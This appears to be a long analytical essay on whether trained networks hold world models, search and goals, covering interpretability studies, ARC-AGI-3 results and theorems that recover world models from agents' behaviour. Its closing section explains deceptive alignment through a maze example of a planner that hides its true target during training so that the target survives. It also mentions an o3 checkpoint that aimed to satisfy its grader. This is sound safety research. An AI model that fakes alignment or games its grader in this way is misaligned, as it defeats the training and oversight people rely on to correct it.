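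A negative result about planetary orbits has held up better. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a transformer to predict simulated orbits, which it did well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that fitted them best made no physical sense and changed with the sample of data. This isn't very surprising, because a network can extend an ellipse without computing forces. The network may still store something like Newton's law in a form that this test missed, as happened with the street map.

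Akarsh Kumar and colleagues offered a more general reason for doubt that year, the *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis. They compared small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. In one, which people had evolved by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In another, which had been trained by gradient descent to copy the picture, changing a weight usually distorted the whole skull. Their outputs are nearly identical, but only the first network has separate parts for separate features. However, each network draws just one picture, so nothing in training favors representing the mouth separately from the eyes. The five hidden processes, by contrast, varied independently, and the network did separate them.

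### Chess and Sokoban

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in the chess program Leela without the conventional search it is normally combined with. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the network's stored information about the square where that later move would land also impaired its choice of the current move unusually badly. The result covers only difficult puzzles selected for the study, and following one good line is a more limited ability than comparing several.

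How far a transformer can look ahead in a single pass depends on how many layers it has. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The paper also proves that training can find this solution, given suitable worked examples.

Stronger evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a model of its rules. For each square, they could decode from its network which way the agent would later step onto the square and which way it would push a box off it. Editing this information made the agent carry out a different plan.

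*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the features of such planning. The agent refines its plan over several rounds of internal computation and revises it when a route is blocked or worse than another. It extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and can extend several partial plans at once. This comes close to search, which here means generating candidates and comparing their results.

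Nobody programmed a search into this agent, but its design and training favoured planning. Its network has working memory, is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and repeats its computation several times before each move. It was trained on a task in which careless moves can lead to failure. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes similar Sokoban networks as "trained for planning".

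### Planned words

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a case of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though language models learn mostly from text, where a badly planned word does little harm. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active at the end of the first line, before the model began writing the second. Changing these features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reports an independent replication on open models.

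Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning strictly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to decode the word in advance isn't enough, because outputs can be predictable without being planned, as in a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6.

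Researchers tested open models from the Qwen-3 family with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five often corrected the models that had failed, so even some of the weaker models had part of the mechanism.

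Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the model's target rhyme sound, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words did. The model usually relied on a simpler heuristic. Near the end of the second line, it used the sound at the end of the first line to find a matching word, without choosing the rhyme in advance.

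Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning develops piecemeal, with separate circuits for separate tasks, and becomes more common in larger models. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an" in its training text, it still continues from the correct word, so it never has to build on its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output, could encourage planning more. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise separates plans that a probe can decode from those that affect the output, and finds that the second kind depends on a model's size and architecture.

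Even the rabbit example does not demonstrate search. Several candidate words were active, but nobody has shown that the model predicted where each would lead and compared the results. The planned word is a kind of target, but it isn't a goal in the strict sense, because it lasts for one line and a goal has to guide actions across many situations.

### Stored phrases and working sums

Simple rules can account for much of what small language models do. In 2024 Timothy Nguyen compared transformers with rules based on how often short sequences of words appear in their training data. The best rule matched the transformer's top prediction 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. But Nguyen picked the best rule for each context after seeing the transformer's prediction, and a program that used these rules would need a way to choose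 among them without it. If disagreements were independent, even a 79% match rate on each token would mean matching the transformer on every token of a 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time.

In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by training transformers on random strings. These have no patterns to learn, so a network must have memorised anything it gets right. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 270-million-parameter chess network of Ruoss and colleagues could have memorised less than a hundredth of its training answers, compared with the twenty-fifth that its raw size would allow. A trillion-parameter model could hold about 450 gigabytes, if the same rate applies to networks that large.

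When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorised it until they were full. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. This is very direct evidence that limited size pushes a network away from being a lookup table, but it doesn't show whether the network moves towards a world model or better heuristics.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied one such change in detail in a tiny transformer they trained to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on all others. Much later it learned to represent each number as an angle and add the angles, which works for every pair. Training penalised large weights, and under this penalty the network eventually discarded the memorised answers.

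Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method to add. When Anthropic analyzed how it computed 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum and another looked up its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95. This still counts as addition by Levesque's standard, but the estimate has to be accurate enough to determine the other digits, and nothing in the method guarantees this for much longer numbers.

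### The lookup table theory

If language models mostly store and recombine, they should do badly at anything unfamiliar. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* holds that they have more training data than people but generalise worse, so the rarity of a task should predict their failures better than it predicts human failures. For example, someone who plays chess well should be only a little worse at "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules, while a language model should be much worse. Under the theory, a model can still do a rare task if the task splits into common ones. Few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each request is routine on its own.

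ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made games on coloured grids, is a good test because its designers tried to make every game new. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

The early failures looked as the theory would predict. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both kept mistaking the new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of another game while wrongly believing that its clicks teleported the character, then failed the second because it kept that belief.

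By November these failures had disappeared from the strongest models:

| 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models | below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

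The November figures are from ARC Prize's results table. They were probably measured with the more generous kind of setup, since the same table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%.

A defender of the theory can reply that developers had by then trained their models on similar games, which is quite possible because 25 of the games are public and anyone can invent more. But training data can't explain the difference between the two September scores, because the model had the same parameters and the same training in both cases. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other setup preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next. This better working memory raised the model's score by 37 percentage points.

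OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July. Preserving GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing long histories tripled its score, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. The amount of reasoning at each step mattered less. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the setup with preserved reasoning even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

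The theory could still be made to fit these results by counting the setup as part of the task, or by treating exploring, guessing rules and planning as common subtasks, but then almost any success would fit it. Testing it requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. The theory's comparison with people does give a clear prediction, which failed in these games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

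### Models written as programs

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Marcus had argued for years that AI would need symbolic world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) accepts that Astra builds and manipulates them. Marcus says the key question is how robust this ability is.

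Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, made the world model and the search explicit. Schema is software that has a language model write its theory of the game as a program, which predicts what the screen will show after each action. Schema replays every past action through the program and reports each wrong prediction so that the language model can correct its theory. The language model then names a situation to reach, and a standard search algorithm uses the program to look for a sequence of actions that leads there. Schema carries out the plan in the real game one action at a time and stops as soon as something unexpected happens.

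On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding setup, where it could already write notes and run code, and 99.2% with Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4% to 86.1%. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
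| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search | 59.2% |
| No check during play | 52.4% |

In one game level, the version without search had a program that reproduced all 252 past transitions. That version still took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the complete version, because the language model had to plan the route itself. So an agent can have an accurate model and use it poorly. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in an earlier system, which built useful programs but was unreliable at using them and at exploring.

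People designed Schema around a model and a search, so its success doesn't show that training produces either. It does show that both save actions, which ARC-AGI-3 counts. Neither is essential, since versions missing one or the other still scored nearly 60%. They also don't require a huge model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard in December using an open model with 176 billion parameters, a single graphics card and no internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts instead of training on the test games.

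### Which claims hold in which systems

None of the systems below can be a complete lookup table, since each handles far more situations than it could store. The evidence for the other three claims varies:

| System | World model | Search | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello transformer | yes, and it affects the moves | not shown | not shown |
| Taxi transformer, random walks | yes, including the effects of turns | not shown | destination in the input |
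| Taxi transformer, shortest routes | weak | not shown | destination in the input |
| Leela's network | represents some future moves | one line of play, in selected puzzles | not tested |
| Sokoban agent | represents the results of its plans | yes | targets visible on the board |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing verse | not tested | a planned word, but no comparison shown | lasts one line |
| Language models with Schema | yes, as a program | yes, with supplied tools | worked out from each game |

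The evidence is strongest for world models, though most of it comes from small networks whose worlds have a known, orderly structure. Researchers choose such worlds because they need to know the structure before they can look for it inside a network. Search has appeared in systems that can compute repeatedly before acting, as in Sokoban, or that can write and run programs.

There is much less evidence for goals than for world models. In nearly every case, the target comes from the input or the game in progress. The late o3 checkpoint behaved as if it had a more lasting aim, satisfying its grader, but nobody has yet located that aim inside the network.

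## Theorems that recover a world model from behaviour, 2024 to 2026

A theorem can cover every system that performs well enough, whatever is inside it, while findings from inside one trained network may not hold for another. In the strongest theorems so far, an outsider gives a capable agent a series of carefully chosen problems and uses the agent's choices to work out how its environment behaves.

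### Boots and a sprinkler

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that keep choosing well when their environment changes. Suppose a gardener must choose between boots and shoes without seeing the lawn. Boots are worth one unit more than shoes if the grass is wet and one unit less if it is dry, and a sprinkler is one of the things that can wet the grass. Richens and Everitt describe such a world with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probabilities of each effect given its causes. Anyone who has the network can predict the results of interventions, such as how likely the grass is to be wet if someone switches the sprinkler on by hand.

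The gardener has to choose well after each of a large set of changes to this world. A change can fix any variable at a chosen value or shift it by some rule, and a lottery can decide which of several changes happens. The gardener knows the odds of the lottery but not its result. The theorem also assumes that an outside questioner knows the payoffs and that the gardener's choice doesn't affect the grass or the sprinkler. Finally, it assumes that the best choice depends on how likely the grass is to be wet, because if boots were always best, the gardener could choose well without knowing anything about this world.

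Suppose the grass gets wet 80% of the time when someone switches the sprinkler on. The questioner wants to learn this figure from the gardener's choices alone, and announces a lottery. With probability q someone will switch the sprinkler on, and otherwise someone will dry the grass. If q is 1, boots are better by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units on average. If q is 0, shoes are better by a full unit. In between, the average advantage of boots is

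0.6q − (1 − q),

which is zero at q = 0.625. The questioner raises q gradually and notes where the gardener changes from shoes to boots. If P is the unknown probability of wet grass, the change comes at q = 1/(2P), so a change at 0.625 gives P = 0.8.

A similar lottery, in which someone either switches the sprinkler off or soaks the grass, shows how often the grass is wet with the sprinkler off. If the answer is 10%, the sprinkler must affect the grass. If the questioner then leaves the sprinkler alone and finds that the grass is wet 45% of the time, the sprinkler must be on half the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The questioner next asks about whatever controls the sprinkler, such as a timer, and so on up the chain of causes.

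Richens and Everitt prove that, if the agent always chooses perfectly, this method recovers every cause that leads to the payoff, along with all the probabilities. It fails only in finely balanced worlds, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but never their average. They also prove the converse, that anyone with the network can work out the best choice after any such change.

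For an imperfect agent, the error grows in proportion to its regret, as long as the regret is small. If the gardener's choices may fall short of the best by up to 0.05 units on average, the gardener could switch from shoes to boots anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656. The questioner could then only narrow P to between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling the regret roughly doubles this range, and a cause with a slight effect can disappear from the recovered network.

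This result also limits what training can achieve. Records of sprinklers and wet grass show that the two go together, but without further assumptions they don't show which causes which. If a training method could produce a robust gardener from these records alone, the questioner could use the gardener to find out the direction of causation. So no such method exists, however large the network or however long it trains.

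*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a post from a fellowship programme run by Alex Altair, objects that real agents are not told of every change and have to notice changes with their own senses. Richens and Everitt answer that coping without being told is harder. An agent that can do so could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to it too.

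The assumption that choices don't affect the world is more restrictive. It holds for classifying images or predicting prices but excludes most tasks in control and reinforcement learning, including the maze of 100 cells. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to work without it.

### Betting on a transition

A year later, Richens and colleagues proved a similar theorem for agents that do affect their environment. This time the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

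A goal can require a particular state or action now, at the next step or eventually. It can also combine these requirements into a sequence, or allow a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of requirements in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, and for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy succeeds half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

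Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the probability that the questioner recovers. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines a P̂ for every transition such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The recovery algorithm gets the agent to bet. Suppose the questioner wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. The goal is to go to s, take action a and see what happens, 100 times over. The agent can achieve it in either of two ways:

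- its very first action is a, and at most k of the 100 tries lead to s′;
- its very first action is some other action b, and more than k of them do.

The first action is therefore a bet on the number of successes. After that, the agent can improve its chances only by continuing to return to s, which it can always do because there is no deadline. The number of successes then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin.

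If p is 0.3, there is a 46% chance of at most 29 successes in 100 trials and a 55% chance of at most 30. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" for every k up to 29, and on "at most k" from 30 on. The questioner takes the midpoint of 29 and 30 and estimates p as 29.5/100 = 0.295.

An imperfect agent may place the worse bet when the two are close. At k = 28, "at most k" wins 38% of the time and "more than k" 62%. If δ is 0.5, either bet is acceptable, because the worse one is more than half as likely to win. The change could then come a little early or late:

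| Permitted shortfall δ | k at which the agent may first bet on "at most k" | Estimate of p | Largest error under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.295 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 29 to 31 | 0.285 to 0.305 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.275 to 0.315 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.235 to 0.355 | 0.145 |

The real errors are smaller than the theorem's bound because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is rarely tight. Each try adds two requirements to the goal and the first action adds one, so a goal with 100 tries has depth 201. Quadrupling the number of tries halves the bound. For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

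Depth can make up for poor performance. The same guarantee holds for an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate with 10,000 tries as for a perfect agent with 100. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that mostly fails at very long tasks must have learned an accurate model, if its success rate stays above some fixed fraction of the best.

The method can miss rare events. If p is 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance of no successes in 100 tries, so a perfect agent places the same bets as it would if p were zero. It needs to model such a transition only if its goals are deep enough for the difference between p and zero to change its bets.

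### Looking one step ahead

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the outcome of its next action, its choices put no limits on any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose one switch turns on a light 90% of the time and another 60%. An agent that wants the light on at the next step presses the first. It would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%, so its choice shows which switch is more reliable, but either probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Estimating the probabilities requires long goals, because only these make the agent judge whether a transition will succeed more than a chosen number of times.

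Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, then compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The mean errors for three of these amounts were:

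| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked when the agents did well on average. Going beyond depth 50 hardly helped, probably because the agents' own knowledge was limited. After 500 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 state-action pairs about five times. If the true probability is 0.2, a frequency from five tries is off by 0.13 on average, and one from 100 tries is off by 0.03. These are close to the errors in the last column, so the algorithm was probably recovering the agents' own estimates almost exactly.

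But Richens and colleagues programmed these agents to build an explicit model, by estimating the transition probabilities from experience, and to plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. If the sprinkler and the grass change within the same time step, the transition probabilities give the frequency of each combination but not which one causes the other. An agent can achieve every goal in the unchanged garden without knowing this, but it needs to know once someone starts switching the sprinkler by hand.

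### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents δ has to be below 0.5, because an agent that bets by tossing a coin always wins at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet nothing can be learned from its bets. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker. With 100 tries, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error rises from 0.051 to 0.081.

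Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually take action a in state s 100 times, without noticing. Its only real decision is the first one, which requires knowing p. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might be false if the agent were penalised for taking too long. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

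Goyal and Yadav take another approach to hidden states in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (ICML 2026). They assume that the questioner can reset the environment, recreate the same history and ask again. If an agent performs perfectly on a rich enough set of goals, its behaviour then reveals how its observations depend on its actions, which is more natural to expect of an agent that never sees the states themselves. The resets needn't be exact, because accepting histories that lead to nearly the same belief state adds only a small, bounded error. It also reduces the number of samples exponentially.

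Another of Cifuentes's results uses simpler goals. The goal "at most 30 successes in 100 tries", written out in full, covers about 5 × 10²⁵ different sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes instead offers a choice between two sequences, r successes in a row and 100 failures in a row. When p is 0.3, the run of successes is more likely for r up to 29, and the run of failures is more likely from 30 on. This switch places p between 0.297 and 0.302, a narrower range than the original bets give. The error shrinks as (log n)/n, but this faster rate applies only to agents that don't choose at random.

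The greater precision comes from comparing extremely unlikely events. The chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁵. The theorem requires the agent's chance of success to be close to the best possible, even when the best possible is that small. The agent would never succeed at such a goal during training, so training could hardly reward the right choice. An agent might still choose correctly by calculating the odds, but it would then already have the model that the theorem is meant to recover.

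### How many bits one policy carries

An agent with a single objective reveals less, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent sees the state, never acts at random and maximises a reward that depends on the state and accumulates over time. Touchette and Lloyd's bound also related control to information, but it covered only entropy reduction in a single step.

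Suppose an observer starts out believing that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. With S states and m actions, learning the best policy gives the observer exactly

S log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state also swaps those actions in the best policy for that state. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of possible environments. There are m^S policies, and almost every environment has only one best policy, so learning that policy narrows the possible environments to one part in m^S.

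For 100 states and four actions this comes to 200 bits, the same as the length of the table for a single target in the maze. Every bit of the table carries information about the world. But specifying all the transition probabilities takes 39,600 independent numbers, so 200 bits describe them only very partially. The figure also assumes that the observer knows nothing at the start. Someone who already knows that the environment is a grid with 180 possible walls needs only 180 bits for the whole map, so no policy could give them 200.

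The result fits the theorem about agents that look one step ahead. Learning that the first light switch is better than the second provides one bit of information because it rules out half of the possibilities, but it doesn't limit either probability alone. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

### Models of the world, the agent and both together

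An agent that follows a fixed routine can work with a much smaller model than one that must be ready for any goal. Zhu notes that people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions jointly. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, argue that the first step is to specify what such a model predicts. A model of the environment predicts observations from any actions the agent might take, while a model of the agent predicts actions from any observations it might receive. A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that occur when this agent meets this environment.

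Their example is a hidden bit with two possible actions. One action resets the bit with a coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of the bit. If the readings are right 80% of the time, each multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 4 or by ¼. An agent that leaves the bit alone for long enough can build up odds of 4, 16, 64 and so on without limit, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, it gets at most three readings before the next reset, and only seven different odds can occur.

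A finite joint model can predict everything this agent will do and see, but not what would happen if the agent waited longer. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's recorded behaviour may have the same limitation. The taxi networks trained on the shortest routes had hardly any map and may be an example of this.

Richens and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming very varied goals. The questioner can ask the agent to repeat any action in any state, so the agent needs a model that covers more than its usual routine. The theorem therefore covers only agents that are already competent far outside any routine.

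### A table that satisfies the theorem

No theorem in this section limits the agent's size, its memory or the time it takes to choose. The recovery algorithm uses only the agent's choices, so it returns the same model for any two agents with the same policy, even if one of them is a giant lookup table.

The number of goals grows doubly exponentially in n, so a table for all goals up to a large depth would be impossibly long. But the algorithm needs only a few of these goals, and the stored answers for them would fit on almost any device. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 tries, the agent needs a first move for each probability and each k from 0 to 99, which makes 200,000 bets of one bit each, or 25 kilobytes. After the first move, it only has to find its way back to s. For that it can use a second table of about 1,200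 bits, which lists one of the five actions for each pair of current state and target. An agent that consisted of these two tables would answer every question perfectly, and the questioner would recover the entire model even though the agent never predicted anything while it ran.

A limit on size would change what this agent contains. For each transition, the 100 stored bets change from "more than k" to "at most k" at a single point. Storing only that point takes 7 bits instead of 100, which reduces the total from 200,000 bits to 14,000. The 2,000 stored points are the transition probabilities, to about two decimal places. A program under pressure to be short would therefore contain a model that anyone could read directly. This conclusion depends on the size limit as well as the theorem.

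Even the shorter program uses its model only to place bets. Changing one of the stored points would change the agent's bet on that transition but not its routes. In a planner that worked out its routes from the same 2,000 numbers, the change would alter both the bet and the routes. As in the maze, the planner becomes worth its length when there are too many kinds of goal to store an answer for each.

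The *Illustrated Summary* makes a related objection to Richens and Everitt's theorem, which is that the term "world model" in their title is misleading because having one depends on internal structure and the theorem is only about behaviour. The recovered model also depends on which variables the questioner asks about. Asking a person about salt, blood pressure and stiff arteries would give one causal diagram, and asking the same person about diet, heart disease and life expectancy would give another. Neither needs to match how that person thinks about health. The post still describes the theorem as a real advance, because it gives a method for finding out what an agent's choices imply about cause and effect.

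Richens and colleagues argue that a network's activations must encode the recovered model, because the activations determine the policy, though they don't claim that the agent plans with it. Their claim is true only in a weak sense. While a network answers one question, its activations need to contain only enough information for that answer, but the questioner recovers the model by combining the answers to thousands of questions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a simple function could read the model from the activations, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require.

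The theorem also doesn't show what the agent wants, because the questioner supplies the goals. The result would be the same for an agent that did nothing until someone gave it a task. Planning uses a model and a goal to produce a policy, *inverse reinforcement learning* uses a model and a policy to infer the goal, and Richens and colleagues use a goal and a policy to recover the model. Behaviour doesn't determine an agent's goal even for an observer who knows its environment, and an observer who knows neither the model nor the goal can infer even less.

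### No model-free path?

Richens and colleagues draw several wider conclusions, the boldest being that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Many later systems learned by trial and error without a component for predicting the results of actions. This approach appealed partly because modelling the real world is difficult. Richens and colleagues answer that a general agent has to learn a model anyway, so designers might as well build one in.

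The first half of this answer is right about agents that meet the theorem's conditions, but the second half doesn't follow. If trial and error produces a sufficiently general agent, the theorem implies that the agent has already learned the necessary information without anyone building a model for it. The Sokoban agent that learned to plan without a model of the rules is an example. Only experiments can answer the separate question of whether explicit models make training more efficient or more reliable.

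Many useful agents may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. The agent has to place its bet before the first try, so it must know the odds in advance. A person in an unfamiliar building would lose many such bets but could still find the exit by exploring. Regret here means falling short of a policy that suits the true probabilities from the start, so an agent that learns quickly as it goes can have high regret and still do well at most practical tasks. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will need to do some learning as they act in environments that nobody can model well. The theorem also covers only finite, unchanging environments, unlike most places where people want to use AI.

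They suggest that the theorem may explain why training on narrow tasks can produce broad abilities. An agent that has learned to do well at a few simple goals may have all the information it needs for any other goal in the same environment, but it also has to be able to use that information. The agent made of two tables holds a complete model, yet it can't work out what to do for a goal that isn't in its tables. A limit on size and a wide range of training tasks would make such an agent less likely, but the theorem doesn't assume a size limit or any particular kind of training.

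The proposal for safety is more promising. Several approaches to AI safety depend on an accurate model of the environment, which people or software could use to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. A common worry is that agents will become capable in environments that nobody can model. If the theorem applies, people could extract a model from the agent itself, and the model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks. The method also works for an agent with false beliefs, as long as it acts almost perfectly given those beliefs. It then recovers what the agent believes, which could be just as useful for checking its plans.

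At present, however, the method suits only small environments. The 20-state example has 2,000 transition probabilities, and finding each one takes up to seven questions if the questioner halves the range of k every time. An environment with a million states and ten actions has 10¹³ transition probabilities. The questioner must also be able to list the states and describe the goals in terms of them. When an agent knows more than its supervisors, the facts they most need may concern things they have no words for and so can't offer it a bet on. The method also depends on the agent really pursuing every goal it receives, including strange ones that only a questioner would set.

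## What follows for deceptive and goal-directed AI, 2019 to 2026

A trained system may score well because it pursues what its developers want, or because it expects high scores to protect a different goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues named the second case *deceptive alignment* in 2019. Some of the best-known arguments for expecting it start from resource limits, since a short program with a simple goal and a good world model could work out for itself how to get high reward. However, a goal and a world model are not enough to make a system deceptively aligned.

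### What deceptive alignment requires

Suppose a planner in the maze of 100 cells has the red cell as its target, while training rewards it for reaching the blue one. Ten training episodes remain, and people will then use the planner for 1,000 more. If it goes to the red cell now, it gets there once before training replaces its target. If it goes to the blue cell in all ten episodes, it never reaches the red cell during training but may reach it 1,000 times afterwards. Going to the blue cell during training is the better plan if the planner's target has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving.

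To choose this plan, the planner needs a world model that covers training as well as the maze, because otherwise it can't predict losing its target. Its goal has to extend to later episodes, or one visit to the red cell now will outweigh anything that happens afterwards. It also has to work out that going to the blue cell now leads to visits to the red cell later. Hubinger and colleagues add that it must predict that the threat of modification will end at some point. If any of these conditions is missing, the planner heads for the red cell and training corrects it.

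In the maze, a size limit works against including training in the planner's world model. An honest planner, which targets the blue cell, takes 2,407 bits. A deceptive planner takes the same 2,407 for its map, its search and the red cell, plus a description of how training works. If that description takes 300 bits, the deceptive planner takes 2,707 in total, so a size limit favours the honest one. An agent can also score well without the description, because what happens to its parameters after an episode can't affect its score in that episode. Nayebi stressed that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish situations its tasks never test.

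Language models learn about training in another way, from text that includes papers, news and forum posts about how developers train them. Predicting that text takes some knowledge of the subject, so the training data puts this information into the model whatever the resource limits are. A limit on model size may favour storing the information once, in a form that many tasks can share.

A lasting goal such as "reach the red cell in every episode" takes hardly more bits to store than "reach it in this one", but training doesn't necessarily favour it. Training compares scores within episodes, so caring about later episodes makes a difference only if it changes what the system does in the current one. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes two ways such a goal could still arise. Training might happen to produce it before the system understands its own situation. Or, once the system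 understands its situation, small changes that give it a lasting goal might raise its scores by giving it a new reason to aim for high ones.

The reasoning that connects the goal to training takes only a few steps, so a limit on serial depth doesn't rule it out. A limit on time counts against it, though perhaps only slightly.

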